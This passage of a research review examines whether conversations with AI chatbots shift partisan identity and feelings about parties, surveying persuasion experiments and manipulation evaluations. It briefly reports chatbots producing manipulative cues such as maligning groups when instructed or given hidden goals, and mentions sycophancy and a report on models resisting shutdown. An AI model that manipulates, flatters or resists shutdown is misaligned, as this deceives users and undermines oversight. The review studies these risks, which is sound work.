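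The study has weaknesses. Only about a third of the leaners answered the June survey, and with full controls the effect on identification falls just short of statistical significance. The 2008 Democratic contest was unusually exciting, and the letter had a larger effect on registration among people who leaned Democratic. The survey also used the standard party question, so we don't know whether recipients began to say "we" about their party. Some may have called themselves Democrats simply because they had registered as Democrats, though the changes in votes and ratings suggest that this wasn't the only reason.

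Leaners are also easier to move than a lifelong Democrat like Carol. When the researchers added unregistered people who already identified with a party, the effects on votes and ratings shrank. Still, if dissonance is the right explanation, the letter worked by getting people to act. A chatbot that helped an undecided user register with a party could have a similar effect without discussing any issue.

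### Talking with opponents

Talking with a stranger is the closest human equivalent to talking with a chatbot. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls about their perfect day. All 478 participants in the first study talked with a supporter of the other party, but only a randomly chosen group learned this before the call. The calls typically lasted 12 minutes. Afterward, people who had known their partner's party rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer than people who had not.

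Suppose Frank, the Republican who gave his own side 80 and the other side 20, was rating the two parties' voters. An average effect from the calls would raise his rating of Democrats to 29. His rating of Republicans would stay at 80, because the calls had no detectable effect on warmth toward people's own party. His affective polarization would fall from 60 points to 51, with no sign that he had become less of a Republican.

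When Santoro and Broockman contacted participants again three months later, the 9 degrees had vanished completely.

Their second study, with 338 people, varied the topic. As before, talking about a perfect day made people warmer toward the other side. Explaining what they liked about their own party, or disliked about the other one, had no significant effect. People who had explained their own party's strengths also felt less listened to.

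However, some political conversations do reduce polarization. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) offered left-wing and right-wing Brazilians about twice the daily minimum wage to discuss policy with an opponent on a video call for at least 30 minutes. The gap between participants' ratings of the two sides shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations, more than a quarter of its size in the control group. In a separate test with real money, the share who would rather give it to a well-off household on their own side than to a poor household on the other side fell from 11% to 4%.

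The calls had the largest effects on the most hostile participants, who had also been the most pessimistic about the conversation. Before the calls, 63% of all participants predicted that a political conversation with an opponent would end in a hostile confrontation. These calls may have worked when Santoro and Broockman's political ones did not because they went better than participants expected. Another possible reason is that the Brazilians discussed policies, on which opponents often agree more than they expect, while the Americans had to defend or attack the parties themselves.

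Participants in Brazil also rated their own side somewhat lower after the call, but the Americans did not. Talking with an opponent may therefore loosen attachment to one's own side as well as reduce hostility. This evidence is only suggestive, because few Brazilians identify with a party and the researchers asked about the left and the right instead.

Combs, Tierney and colleagues, in *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, examined whether people need to know they are talking with an opponent for the conversation to reduce polarization. They paired Democrats with Republicans for anonymous text chats of up to a week about immigration or gun control. The app labeled each partner's party correctly, left it out, or falsely gave it as the participant's own. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same topic. Several days later, everyone answered a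 survey that appeared to be about health.

On an index that combined issue opinions with feelings about the parties, people who had chatted were 0.22 standard deviations less polarized than the essay writers. The separate results are less impressive for party feeling. The effect on issue opinions was 0.19 and statistically significant, while the effect on feelings was 0.14 and could easily be chance. The label seemed to matter for feelings:

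| What the app showed about the partner's party | Reduction in affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| The true party | 0.21 |
| A false label, the participant's own party | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.05 |

Only the result for true labels differs significantly from zero, and only narrowly. Combs and colleagues had too few participants to compare the labels reliably. Still, the difference between a true label and no label is consistent with the perfect-day calls, where the whole effect came from knowing the partner's party. A Republican who enjoys a chat with a stranger has no reason to think better of Democrats unless she knows that the stranger is one. The result for false labels is harder to explain this way, since those participants thought they were talking with someone from their own party. Combs and colleagues suggest that people may also become less polarized when someone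 from their own party appears to break the stereotype.

### Talking with people on the same side

Only one of these conversation experiments used questions designed to measure partisan identity. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England. Most of them discussed a government plan on immigration and asylum for half an hour on Zoom, in groups of six to eight. Each group was randomly assigned to be all Labour, all Conservative or evenly mixed.

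After the discussion, people from like-minded groups scored 5 points higher on affective polarization than people from mixed groups. Scores had risen by about 2 points in the like-minded groups and fallen by about 3 in the mixed ones. Mixed groups reduced hostility even though the topic was one of the most divisive issues in British politics.

Hobolt and colleagues also asked how much people agreed with five statements about their own party, similar to those in Bankert and Huddy's partisan identity scale. Agreement rose in like-minded groups relative to mixed ones. This result comes closer than any other in this section to showing that a conversation can change partisan identity itself.

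But the finding is fragile. Essentially all of the effect came from Labour supporters, and Conservatives showed no change in attachment. The researchers tentatively suggest that supporters of a party in opposition feel more need to defend it. They surveyed participants right after the discussion and did not follow up later. The study compared like-minded groups with mixed ones, so it is unclear whether talking with allies strengthened identity or talking with opponents weakened it. The discussions also widened the gap in opinion about the immigration plan by more than a point on an 11-point scale, whereas in Connecticut identity seems to have moved alone.

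### Changing what people see on social media

A half-hour conversation may be too short to affect an attachment that has lasted decades. Experiments with social media feeds last longer. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on either the platform's algorithmic feed or a feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study.

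Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. But on a measure that combined partisanship and affective polarization, the two groups differed by only 0.004 standard deviations.

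The experiment rules out a large, quick spillover into party identification, but not the small, slow one that Highton and Kam's later panel suggests. In that panel, a shift of one standard deviation in opinions was associated with a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations in party identification fifteen years later. At that rate, the change of 0.12 standard deviations in opinions on X would eventually move party identification by about 0.02. The published result implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed an effect that small. The measure also combined two outcomes that could have moved in different ways.

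Turning the algorithm off did not reverse its effect on opinions. Users who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed held the same views as those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after switching. The same process might explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect of removing the algorithm. Similarly, an experiment that takes a chatbot away from people who have used it for years might not reveal how it affected them when they started.

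A more targeted change to the feed did affect feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules. A browser extension moved such posts down the feeds of some participants and added more of them to the feeds of others. The experiment lasted ten days, with feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

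People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward supporters of the other party than their control group, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Plausible values for both effects range from just above zero to more than 4 degrees. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about opponents but not participants' attachment to their own party. Their results suggest that a week of seeing less (or more) hostility can affect feelings about parties when seven weeks of a generally more conservative feed does not.

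### How long do warmer feelings last?

The largest comparison of methods is *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022), which tested 25 ideas for reducing hostility or strengthening support for democracy on 32,059 American partisans. The 25 were chosen as the most promising of 252 ideas submitted by 419 people. Of these, 23 reduced hostility toward the other party, the best by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. Academics who study the subject had expected about half to do so. The most effective introduced people to likable opponents or emphasized an identity that both parties share.

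It is evidently easy to make Americans feel a little warmer toward the other party briefly. Most of these interventions did so, and a chatbot that did the same would only match them. Lasting effects are less common. When Voelkel and colleagues retested ten interventions about two weeks later, six still had a significant effect.

Effects can last longer than that, but they shrink. In Brazil, the change in thermometer ratings faded sharply within about four weeks, then leveled off and was still significant after three months. The effect on decisions about money faded less. Santoro and Broockman's effect was gone by three months. Researchers can't tell from a single survey at the end of a conversation whether an effect will persist or disappear.

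### Do warmer feelings help democracy?

Researchers often justify this work by its benefits for democracy. They argue that voters who hate the other party will forgive their own politicians almost anything, including breaking democratic rules, so reducing the hatred should make voters less forgiving.

Santoro and Broockman found almost no evidence that their perfect-day calls made people more willing to put issues before party when choosing a candidate, more supportive of cooperation between the parties in Congress, or less willing to vote for a candidate of their own party who had violated democratic norms. They had expected this, because a pleasant call could affect voting only if warmth toward the other party's voters spread to its politicians, and people judge the two separately.

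The megastudy had similar results. Six interventions reduced support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and the largest of these effects was about half as large as the largest effect on hostility. Few interventions reduced both hostility and support for undemocratic practices or political violence. Surveys and other experiments have not settled whether affective polarization erodes support for democratic norms either. Hobolt and colleagues cite work by Kingzette and others as evidence that it can, and work by Broockman, Kalla and Westwood that found no such effect.

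Some evidence also supports the argument. In the megastudy, support for undemocratic candidates fell after both interventions that reduced hostility and interventions that reduced support for undemocratic practices. Those that reduced hostility also tended to reduce general distrust and bias about political facts. In Brazil, political conversations lowered support for practices such as ignoring court rulings but did not change support for political violence.

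The Brazilian result is less convincing because hostility and support for anti-democratic practices did not fall most among the same people. Hostility fell most among participants who were hostile at the start and those who had wanted to avoid opponents. Support for anti-democratic practices fell about equally among more and less hostile participants, and fell more among people who had not been avoiding opponents. The conversations may therefore have affected the two attitudes through different mechanisms.

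One could also fairly object that none of these experiments resembles the real problem. A call that makes Americans warmer toward the other party for a few weeks can't show how decades of growing hostility have affected their commitment to democracy. But this objection doesn't prove that the hostility has weakened that commitment.

The Connecticut letter changed how people planned to vote. The perfect-day calls had a much larger effect on warmth toward the other party, but they did not make people less loyal to their own party's candidates. The two studies differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but a small change in attachment to one's own party may matter more in an election than a large change in feelings about the other party.

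### The results side by side

In the table, "points" are points on a 100-point scale unless marked as percentage points, and "SD" means standard deviations. In these studies, 0.1 SD is roughly 2 or 3 points on a feeling thermometer.

| Intervention | Dose | Outcome | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about party registration, Connecticut | One letter | Calling oneself a Democrat or Republican | Up 7 to 8 percentage points | Present after about four months |
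| Video call about a perfect day, US | 12 minutes | Warmth toward out-party voters | Up 9 points | Gone after three months |
| Same call | 12 minutes | Warmth toward in-party voters | No detectable change | Does not apply |
| Video call about the parties' strengths or flaws, US | 14 to 18 minutes | Warmth toward out-party voters | No significant change | No follow-up |
| Political video call, Brazil | 30 minutes or more | Gap in warmth between own side and other side | Down 0.4 SD | Smaller but present after three months |
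| Anonymous text chat about an issue, US | Up to a week | Affective polarization | Down 0.14 SD, not significant | One survey, several days later |
| Like-minded instead of mixed discussion group, England | 30 minutes | Affective polarization | 5 points higher | No follow-up |
| Same groups | 30 minutes | Partisan identity scale | Higher, but only among Labour supporters | No follow-up |
| Switch to X's algorithmic feed, US | Seven weeks | Partisanship and affective polarization combined | No detectable change | No follow-up |
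| Fewer hostile posts on X, US | One week | Warmth toward out-party supporters | Up 2.1 points | One survey, the day after |
| More hostile posts on X, US | One week | Warmth toward out-party supporters | Down 2.5 points | One survey, the day after |
| 25 competing interventions, US | One online session | Hostility toward the out-party | Lower in 23 of 25, by more than 10 points at best | Present after two weeks in 6 of 10 |

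## What do current tests of AI persuasion measure, and what can they miss?

Most tests of AI persuasion measure whether a conversation changes someone's opinion on a policy question. Some measure support for a candidate, or whether people sign a petition or give money. The largest tests did not measure how attached people felt to a party afterward, so they could easily have missed a change in partisan identity. Their results suggest that changing issue opinions alone would change identity very little, but party attachment can also change in other ways.

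### A standard test, step by step

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The experiments ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 and had 76,977 participants in total, counting each experiment separately.

Suppose a Labour supporter named Priya takes part. She passes a short writing test and gives some facts about herself. The survey software picks an issue at random, say public sector pay, and shows her three statements about it. She rates her agreement with each from 0 to 100 and explains her view in a text box. Her ratings are 35, 40 and 45, so her opening score is 40.

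The experiment then randomly determines whether Priya talks with a chatbot that tries to persuade her, which model it runs on, and which of eight strategies it is instructed to use. One strategy relies on facts and evidence, another on stories, and another on drawing out the user's own views before arguing. The most basic instruction is simply to be as persuasive as possible. Priya must take at least two turns and can take up to ten. The average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes.

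Afterward, Priya rates the three statements again, explains any change, answers questions about the conversation and learns what the study was about. If her new ratings are 45, 50 and 55, her closing score is 50.

Priya's change of 10 points is not the persuasive effect, because answers also drift when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. The researchers compare group averages instead, adjusting for opening scores to make the estimate more precise:

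effect = average closing score with a persuasive conversation − average closing score without one

Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the persuasive effect of talking with a chatbot averaged 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with it. In the most persuasive conditions, the effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among those who had disagreed. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from a similar model. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained for conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

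The researchers also tested whether models are more persuasive when given information about the user. In some conversations, they gave the model Priya's opening score and her explanation. In others, they used a longer list of facts, including her age, education, ideology and party affiliation, to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

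The experiment therefore used party affiliation as an input but didn't measure it as an outcome. A model could use Priya's support for Labour to persuade her, but nobody asked her at the end whether she felt any differently about the party. The small gain from personalization suggests that knowing someone's party doesn't help much in an argument about public sector pay. It provides little evidence about the effect of a chatbot that used the same knowledge to praise or attack the party itself.

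### What other tests record

Support for a candidate is closer to partisan identity than opinions about pay are. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the favored candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The favored candidate's opponents moved more than their supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot, and that similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

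Neither account mentions a measure of feelings about the parties, and candidate preference is an imperfect substitute. Frank could turn against Trump for one election and still say "we" about the Republicans. The chatbots were also more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies rather than personality, which looks more like Denise's way of choosing than Carol's. A scale that stops at 100 is also bad at detecting stronger loyalty, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. This may be part of the reason that supporters moved less.

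American tests still usually measure policy attitudes. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked 19,145 people about either a $15 minimum wage or in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. In the second, each chatbot argued against the participant's view and raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

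Every model in that second experiment was more persuasive when it argued for the Democratic position (17 to 26 points) than for the Republican one (8 to 12 points). We can't tell whether the models argue better for Democratic positions or whether the people who heard those arguments were easier to persuade, because the two audiences started with different views. Chen and colleagues did not report whether anyone's feelings about the parties changed, but they recommend that researchers also benchmark the risk of polarization.

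Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied behavior in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had chatbots ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. They also made people more willing to give money to the organization behind the petition.

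This study measured how people felt about a political organization, though not a party. Support for the petition's sponsor rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the second experiment, about as much as support for the petition itself (0.15). Evaluations of an organization are evidently not always harder to change than opinions about its cause. But many participants had probably given the sponsors little thought before, whereas most people have had decades to form opinions of the main parties.

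Google DeepMind tests for manipulation, which it says undermines a person's ability to reason, unlike honest persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on public policy, investments and nutritional supplements with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or reading cards that presented one side of the issue. They could then sign a petition that matched their final position and give part of their bonus to a fictitious nonprofit that shared it. Talking with the model changed beliefs and increased petition signing more than reading the cards did, but it made no significant difference to donations.

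Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues in the model's replies. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it a hidden goal without telling it to manipulate. One of the most common cues was "othering and maligning," which roughly means speaking ill of a group or casting it as alien. People were somewhat more likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained this cue, though that is only a correlation. Disparaging a group seems likely to change how people feel about it, and in politics the group could well be the other party. But the researchers did not ask participants how they felt about the groups the model disparaged.

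The test that makes the most use of party is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which examines whether chatbots influence people the way deliberative polls do. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens receives balanced information, discusses proposals in small groups, questions experts, and gives its opinions before and after. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 Americans either discuss a set of related proposals with one of six chatbots or chat about travel. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade. Average opinions generally shifted in similar directions after the chats and in the polls.

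The two kinds of discussion had different effects on the distance between the parties, which Hewitt and colleagues calculated for each proposal:

partisan gap = | Democrats' average opinion − Republicans' average opinion |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views on the proposals shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. After the conversations with chatbots, it was 0.03 points larger, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The measure uses party only to sort people into two groups. The gap would fall to zero if Democrats and Republicans came to agree about every proposal, even if they despised each other more than before.

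| Test | Participants | Outcomes | Main result | Party feeling or identity as an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977, UK | Agreement with statements on an issue | 9.4 points toward the chatbot's side | No |
| Lin and colleagues | More than 2,300 in the US, plus Canada and Poland | Candidate preference | 2 to 4 points in the US, about 10 elsewhere | None mentioned by Vargiu and Nai or Bailey and Torres |
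| Chen and colleagues | 19,145, on US issues | Support for two policies | 12 to 19 percentage points in the second experiment | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779, UK | Petitions, donations, support for the cause and its sponsor | Signing up by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | No, but feelings about the sponsor |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101, UK, US and India | Beliefs, petitions, donations | More change in policy beliefs and signing than from cards | No |
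| Hewitt and colleagues | 4,088, US | Opinions on 65 proposals | No detectable change in the partisan gap | No, party only divides people into groups |

### What safety rules ask for

Google added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, defines a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings as people interact with it, and if severe harm could reasonably result.

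Google says it assesses new frontier models against its capability levels before first releasing them outside the company. If a model has reached one of these levels, Google has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that release would be safe. The manipulation level is still "exploratory," and Google warns that it may change substantially.

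This definition could cover partisan identity under "beliefs and behavior," and Google counts changes that happen "over the course of interactions," which leaves room for slow ones. But the framework treats manipulation as a kind of misuse, in which someone uses a model to do harm. If a chatbot made millions of people slightly more partisan just by agreeing with them, perhaps no one would have misused it. The manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro also came from the method that Akbulut and colleagues describe, which includes no question about attachment to a party. The researchers acknowledge that experiments with one person and one chatbot only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies.

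European rules depend more heavily on proof of harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause significant harm or are likely to. They write that the Act and the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. To apply such a definition to partisan identity, a regulator would have to show that feeling closer to one party, or colder toward another, harms somebody. That would be hard because there is little evidence that warmer feelings toward opponents make people better democrats.

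Akbulut and colleagues think a manipulative attempt wrongs a person even if it fails, so developers should count attempts as well as measure outcomes. The eight manipulative cues they count could catch a chatbot that maligns one party's voters, but not one that strengthens a user's party loyalty through ordinary friendly agreement, which isn't among the cues.

### Five ways to miss a change in identity

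The simplest way for a test to miss a shift in partisan identity is not to measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues already had a question about party, and could have repeated it at the end of the survey or added a few questions about whether people say "we" when they talk about their party. Few other experiments are large enough to detect the likely effect. If people's ratings of a party have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of two groups of 20,000 has a margin of error of about half a point. One persuasive conversation probably changes feelings about a party by between zero and one point, so a study with a few thousand participants would usually fail to detect the change.

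Most tests also consist of a single session. If each conversation with a chatbot warmed a user toward her party by 0.05 points on the feeling thermometer, researchers would need about 1.9 million people in each group to detect the effect in one session. A user who had one such conversation every day would gain 18 points in a year if none of the effect faded. If it faded as fast as the opinion changes in the British experiments, with about 40% left after a month, her gain would level off at less than 2 points. The follow-up surveys in persuasion tests measure how fast the effect of one conversation fades, but testing whether the effects of repeated conversations add up in this way requires evidence from weeks of ordinary use.

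A third problem is that participants usually argue about one issue, or a few related ones. Covering 707 issues, as the British experiments did, makes the average effect more reliable, but it doesn't show what happens to a person whom a chatbot persuades on twenty of them. This matters most if chatbots tend to push in the same political direction. Democratic arguments were more successful in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, which may reflect such a tendency, but two issues are too few to establish it. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences overall in how six chatbots influenced people's opinions. If that holds more widely, using several chatbots may not give people much balance.

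Averages can hide a change even in a study that does ask about party. Suppose that a chatbot strengthens everyone's existing attachment, and that a study has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. On the seven-point scale of party identification, where strength is the distance from 4, the results might look like this:

| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Everyone's average | Average strength |
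|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| After | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

A researcher who looked only at the average across all participants could miss real changes. For example, average warmth toward the Democratic Party would stay the same if Democrats grew warmer toward it and Republicans grew colder by an offsetting amount.

Balanced designs create a similar problem. Hackenburg and colleagues used both liberal and conservative positions so that their results would not depend on the direction of the argument. If the liberal arguments moved some people slightly toward one party and the conservative arguments moved others slightly toward the other, pooling all the conversations would hide both effects. Researchers would have to analyze the two kinds of argument separately to detect them.

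DeliberationBench gives some reason to measure more than the average change in opinion. People's opinions became more spread out after talking with the chatbots, by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, whereas they had become less spread out in the deliberative polls. The gap between the parties barely changed, so the added spread apparently did not follow party lines. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, may be responsible, but they did not test this. The increase was also not significantly larger than in the group that chatted about travel (p = 0.07), so the political conversations may not have caused it.

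Finally, most of these tests use chatbots instructed to persuade. In the American election experiment, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). This is very different from ordinary use, such as asking a chatbot to explain a news story or draft a letter to a landlord. Hewitt and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use and found smaller changes in opinion than tests with persuasive chatbots had.

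Instructions to persuade could therefore make the tests overstate how much everyday use changes opinions. Paying participants could have the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would voluntarily keep up long, fact-filled political conversations outside a survey. The tests could also understate how much everyday use changes feelings about parties. The perfect-day calls warmed people toward the other party's voters even though nobody was trying to persuade anyone. A chatbot that rebuts its user's views for nine minutes is probably worse at making people feel they belong in a party than one that listens and agrees.

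### Do issue opinions set an upper bound?

There is a good argument that researchers don't need to measure effects on partisan identity separately, because people change their minds about policies much more easily than they change parties. If a persuasive chatbot moves an opinion by 9 points, it should move party attachment by less, and an ordinary chatbot should move it by less still. The results for issue opinions would then be an upper bound on any effect on identity.

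This works well for spillover. With the earlier assumptions (ten equal issues and a slope of 0.3), even the 15.9-point effect of the most persuasive conditions would change party feeling by only about half a point. After a month, with 40% of the opinion change remaining, the effect on party feeling would be about 0.2 points. The experiment with X's algorithmic feed is consistent with this, since the feed moved opinions a little and the measure of partisanship hardly at all.

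But an upper bound has to hold however the change comes about, and this one fails in two of the experiments without chatbots. The Connecticut letter changed party identification but not issue opinions, and the perfect-day calls involved no discussion of policy. A researcher who measured only issue opinions would probably have found no effect in either case, and would have wrongly concluded that party identification and party feeling could not have changed.

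In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of chatbots on attitudes clearly did not limit their effect on behavior. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations, since a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the two outcomes use different scales, and it concerns behavior rather than identity.

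The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures either. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and even a correlation of 0.5 in the first experiment would be hard to rule out. The results for one strategy, supplying facts about the issue, are better evidence. It was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

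Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already did. Partisan identity might likewise strengthen mostly among people who already agree with their party. Carol already agrees with the Democrats on every issue, so a chatbot can't bring her opinions any closer to the party's. It could still make her prouder to be a Democrat, but an issue test would count her as unpersuaded.

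This doesn't mean that identity is as easy to change as a decision about a petition. Signing takes a minute and commits people to little, while most party attachments last for years. The upper bound is reasonable for a chatbot that argues about policy, but much less reliable for one that praises a party, flatters a partisan or gets someone to act. If registering with a party made people in Connecticut feel closer to it, signing a party's petition might do the same on a smaller scale. The petition experiments did not test this, because they promoted causes instead of parties and did not track how participants felt about the parties.

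## Does talking with an AI that speaks for a party change feelings about the parties?

Talking with a chatbot that speaks for a party does change feelings about the parties, but in most cases only by a few points and not for long. In two papers from the summer of 2026, researchers asked people how they felt about the parties after talking with a chatbot that spoke for Democrats or for Republicans, which the large persuasion tests had not done. People who talked with the other party's chatbot generally became warmer toward that party's supporters. People whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them ended up cooler toward their own side than people whose chatbot agreed. Nearly all of the change in warmth disappeared within a week or a month, and neither team measured whether anyone felt less like a Democrat or a Republican.

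### Separating party from position

When a Democrat and a Republican talk politics, both usually expect to disagree, and often they do. If the Republican likes Democrats less afterward, we can't tell whether he was reacting to his partner's party or to the disagreement. A chatbot can speak for either party and take either side of an issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used one to vary party and position independently in an experiment with 1,983 American partisans.

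Suppose Carol takes part. She rates her feelings toward Democrats and toward Republicans from 0 to 100. She then names gun policy as the issue that matters most to her in the next presidential election and writes a few sentences about it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condenses them into one statement, such as "I believe gun laws should be stricter," and she can correct it. She rates how strongly she agrees with the statement and how strongly she thinks Democrats and Republicans would agree with it.

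Carol then talks with one of four randomly assigned chatbots, which also run on GPT-4.1. The chatbot speaks for either Democrats or Republicans, and it either agrees or disagrees with her. A Republican chatbot that agrees with her begins, "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." After up to four exchanges, Carol answers the same questions again.

Kim and colleagues used the people who talked with the in-party bot that agreed as their comparison group, because people mostly discuss politics with like-minded members of their own party. The table shows how the other groups differed from this group after the conversation. Perceived issue polarization is how far apart a person believes the two parties' supporters stand on the issue that person chose.

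| Outcome | Average before the chat | In-party bot that disagreed | Out-party bot that agreed | Out-party bot that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | 47.5 | −3.1 | −5.3 | −3.0 |
| Warmth toward in-party | 74.1 | −2.3 | −1.0 | −0.7* |
| Warmth toward out-party | 26.6 | +0.9* | +4.3 | +2.3 |
| Perceived issue polarization | 49.5 | −4.6 | −9.6 | −0.9* |
| How extreme the person's own opinion was | | −1.4* | +1.1* | −0.7* |

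\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Participants' own opinions, shown in the last row, hardly moved. Kim and colleagues measured whether people moved toward or away from the middle of the agreement scale, so someone who fell from 90 to 85 became 5 points less extreme. No group's average differed from the comparison group's by more than 1.4 points, whereas the persuasive chatbots in the British experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points. Kim and colleagues would have missed the changes in the other rows if they had measured only issue opinions.

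As with the calls in which human opponents talked about their perfect day, warmer feelings did not change support for political violence or undemocratic practices. Few participants supported either to begin with, so support had little room to fall.

### Cooling toward one's own side, warming toward the other

An in-party bot that disagreed and an out-party bot that agreed both narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties, but in different ways. Suppose Carol is a Democrat who favors stricter gun laws. If she talked with a Democratic bot that opposed them, we would expect her to rate Democrats about 2 points lower than if the bot had agreed with her, and Republicans about the same. If she talked with a Republican bot that favored them, we would expect her to rate Republicans about 4 points higher and Democrats only 1 point lower. Only the drop in her rating of Democrats looks much like a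 weaker attachment to her party.

The conversations also changed how far participants thought they were from each party's supporters. Beforehand, they saw an average distance of 13 points between their own position and that of their party's supporters, and 55 points between themselves and the other side. Talking with a bot that spoke for their own party but disagreed with them increased the perceived distance from their own side by 5.4 points. A bot that spoke for the other party but agreed with them reduced the perceived distance from that side by 11.3 points.

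The evidence for warming is stronger than the evidence for cooling. An out-party bot that agreed with participants made both Democrats and Republicans warmer toward the other side, whether they talked about the economy or a more divisive issue. The cooling appeared mainly among Democrats (3.2 points) and among people who had chosen an issue other than the economy (2.9 points). It was smaller and not statistically significant among Republicans and in conversations about the economy, although these differences between subgroups could be due to chance.

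The same two subgroups, Democrats and people who discussed something other than the economy, also became slightly less extreme in their own opinions after talking with a disagreeing in-party bot, by 2.6 and 2.8 points respectively. Some of them may have cooled toward their party because the bot partly persuaded them, but that probably explains little of the cooling. At the rate from the earlier spillover calculation, 0.3 points of warmth per point of opinion, a 2.8-point shift would cool someone by less than 1 point even if she cared about no other issue.

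### Why might a surprise change feelings?

Kim and colleagues propose that conversations reduce polarization when a speaker takes a position that people don't expect from the speaker's party. People use party labels to guess what a stranger thinks. If a Republican bot opposes stricter gun laws, it fits Carol's picture of Republicans, and she has no reason to revise that picture. If the bot favors them, her guess was wrong, and she has to pay attention to what this speaker thinks instead of judging it as one more Republican. She may then reconsider what Republicans are like, or at least how well someone's party predicts their opinions.

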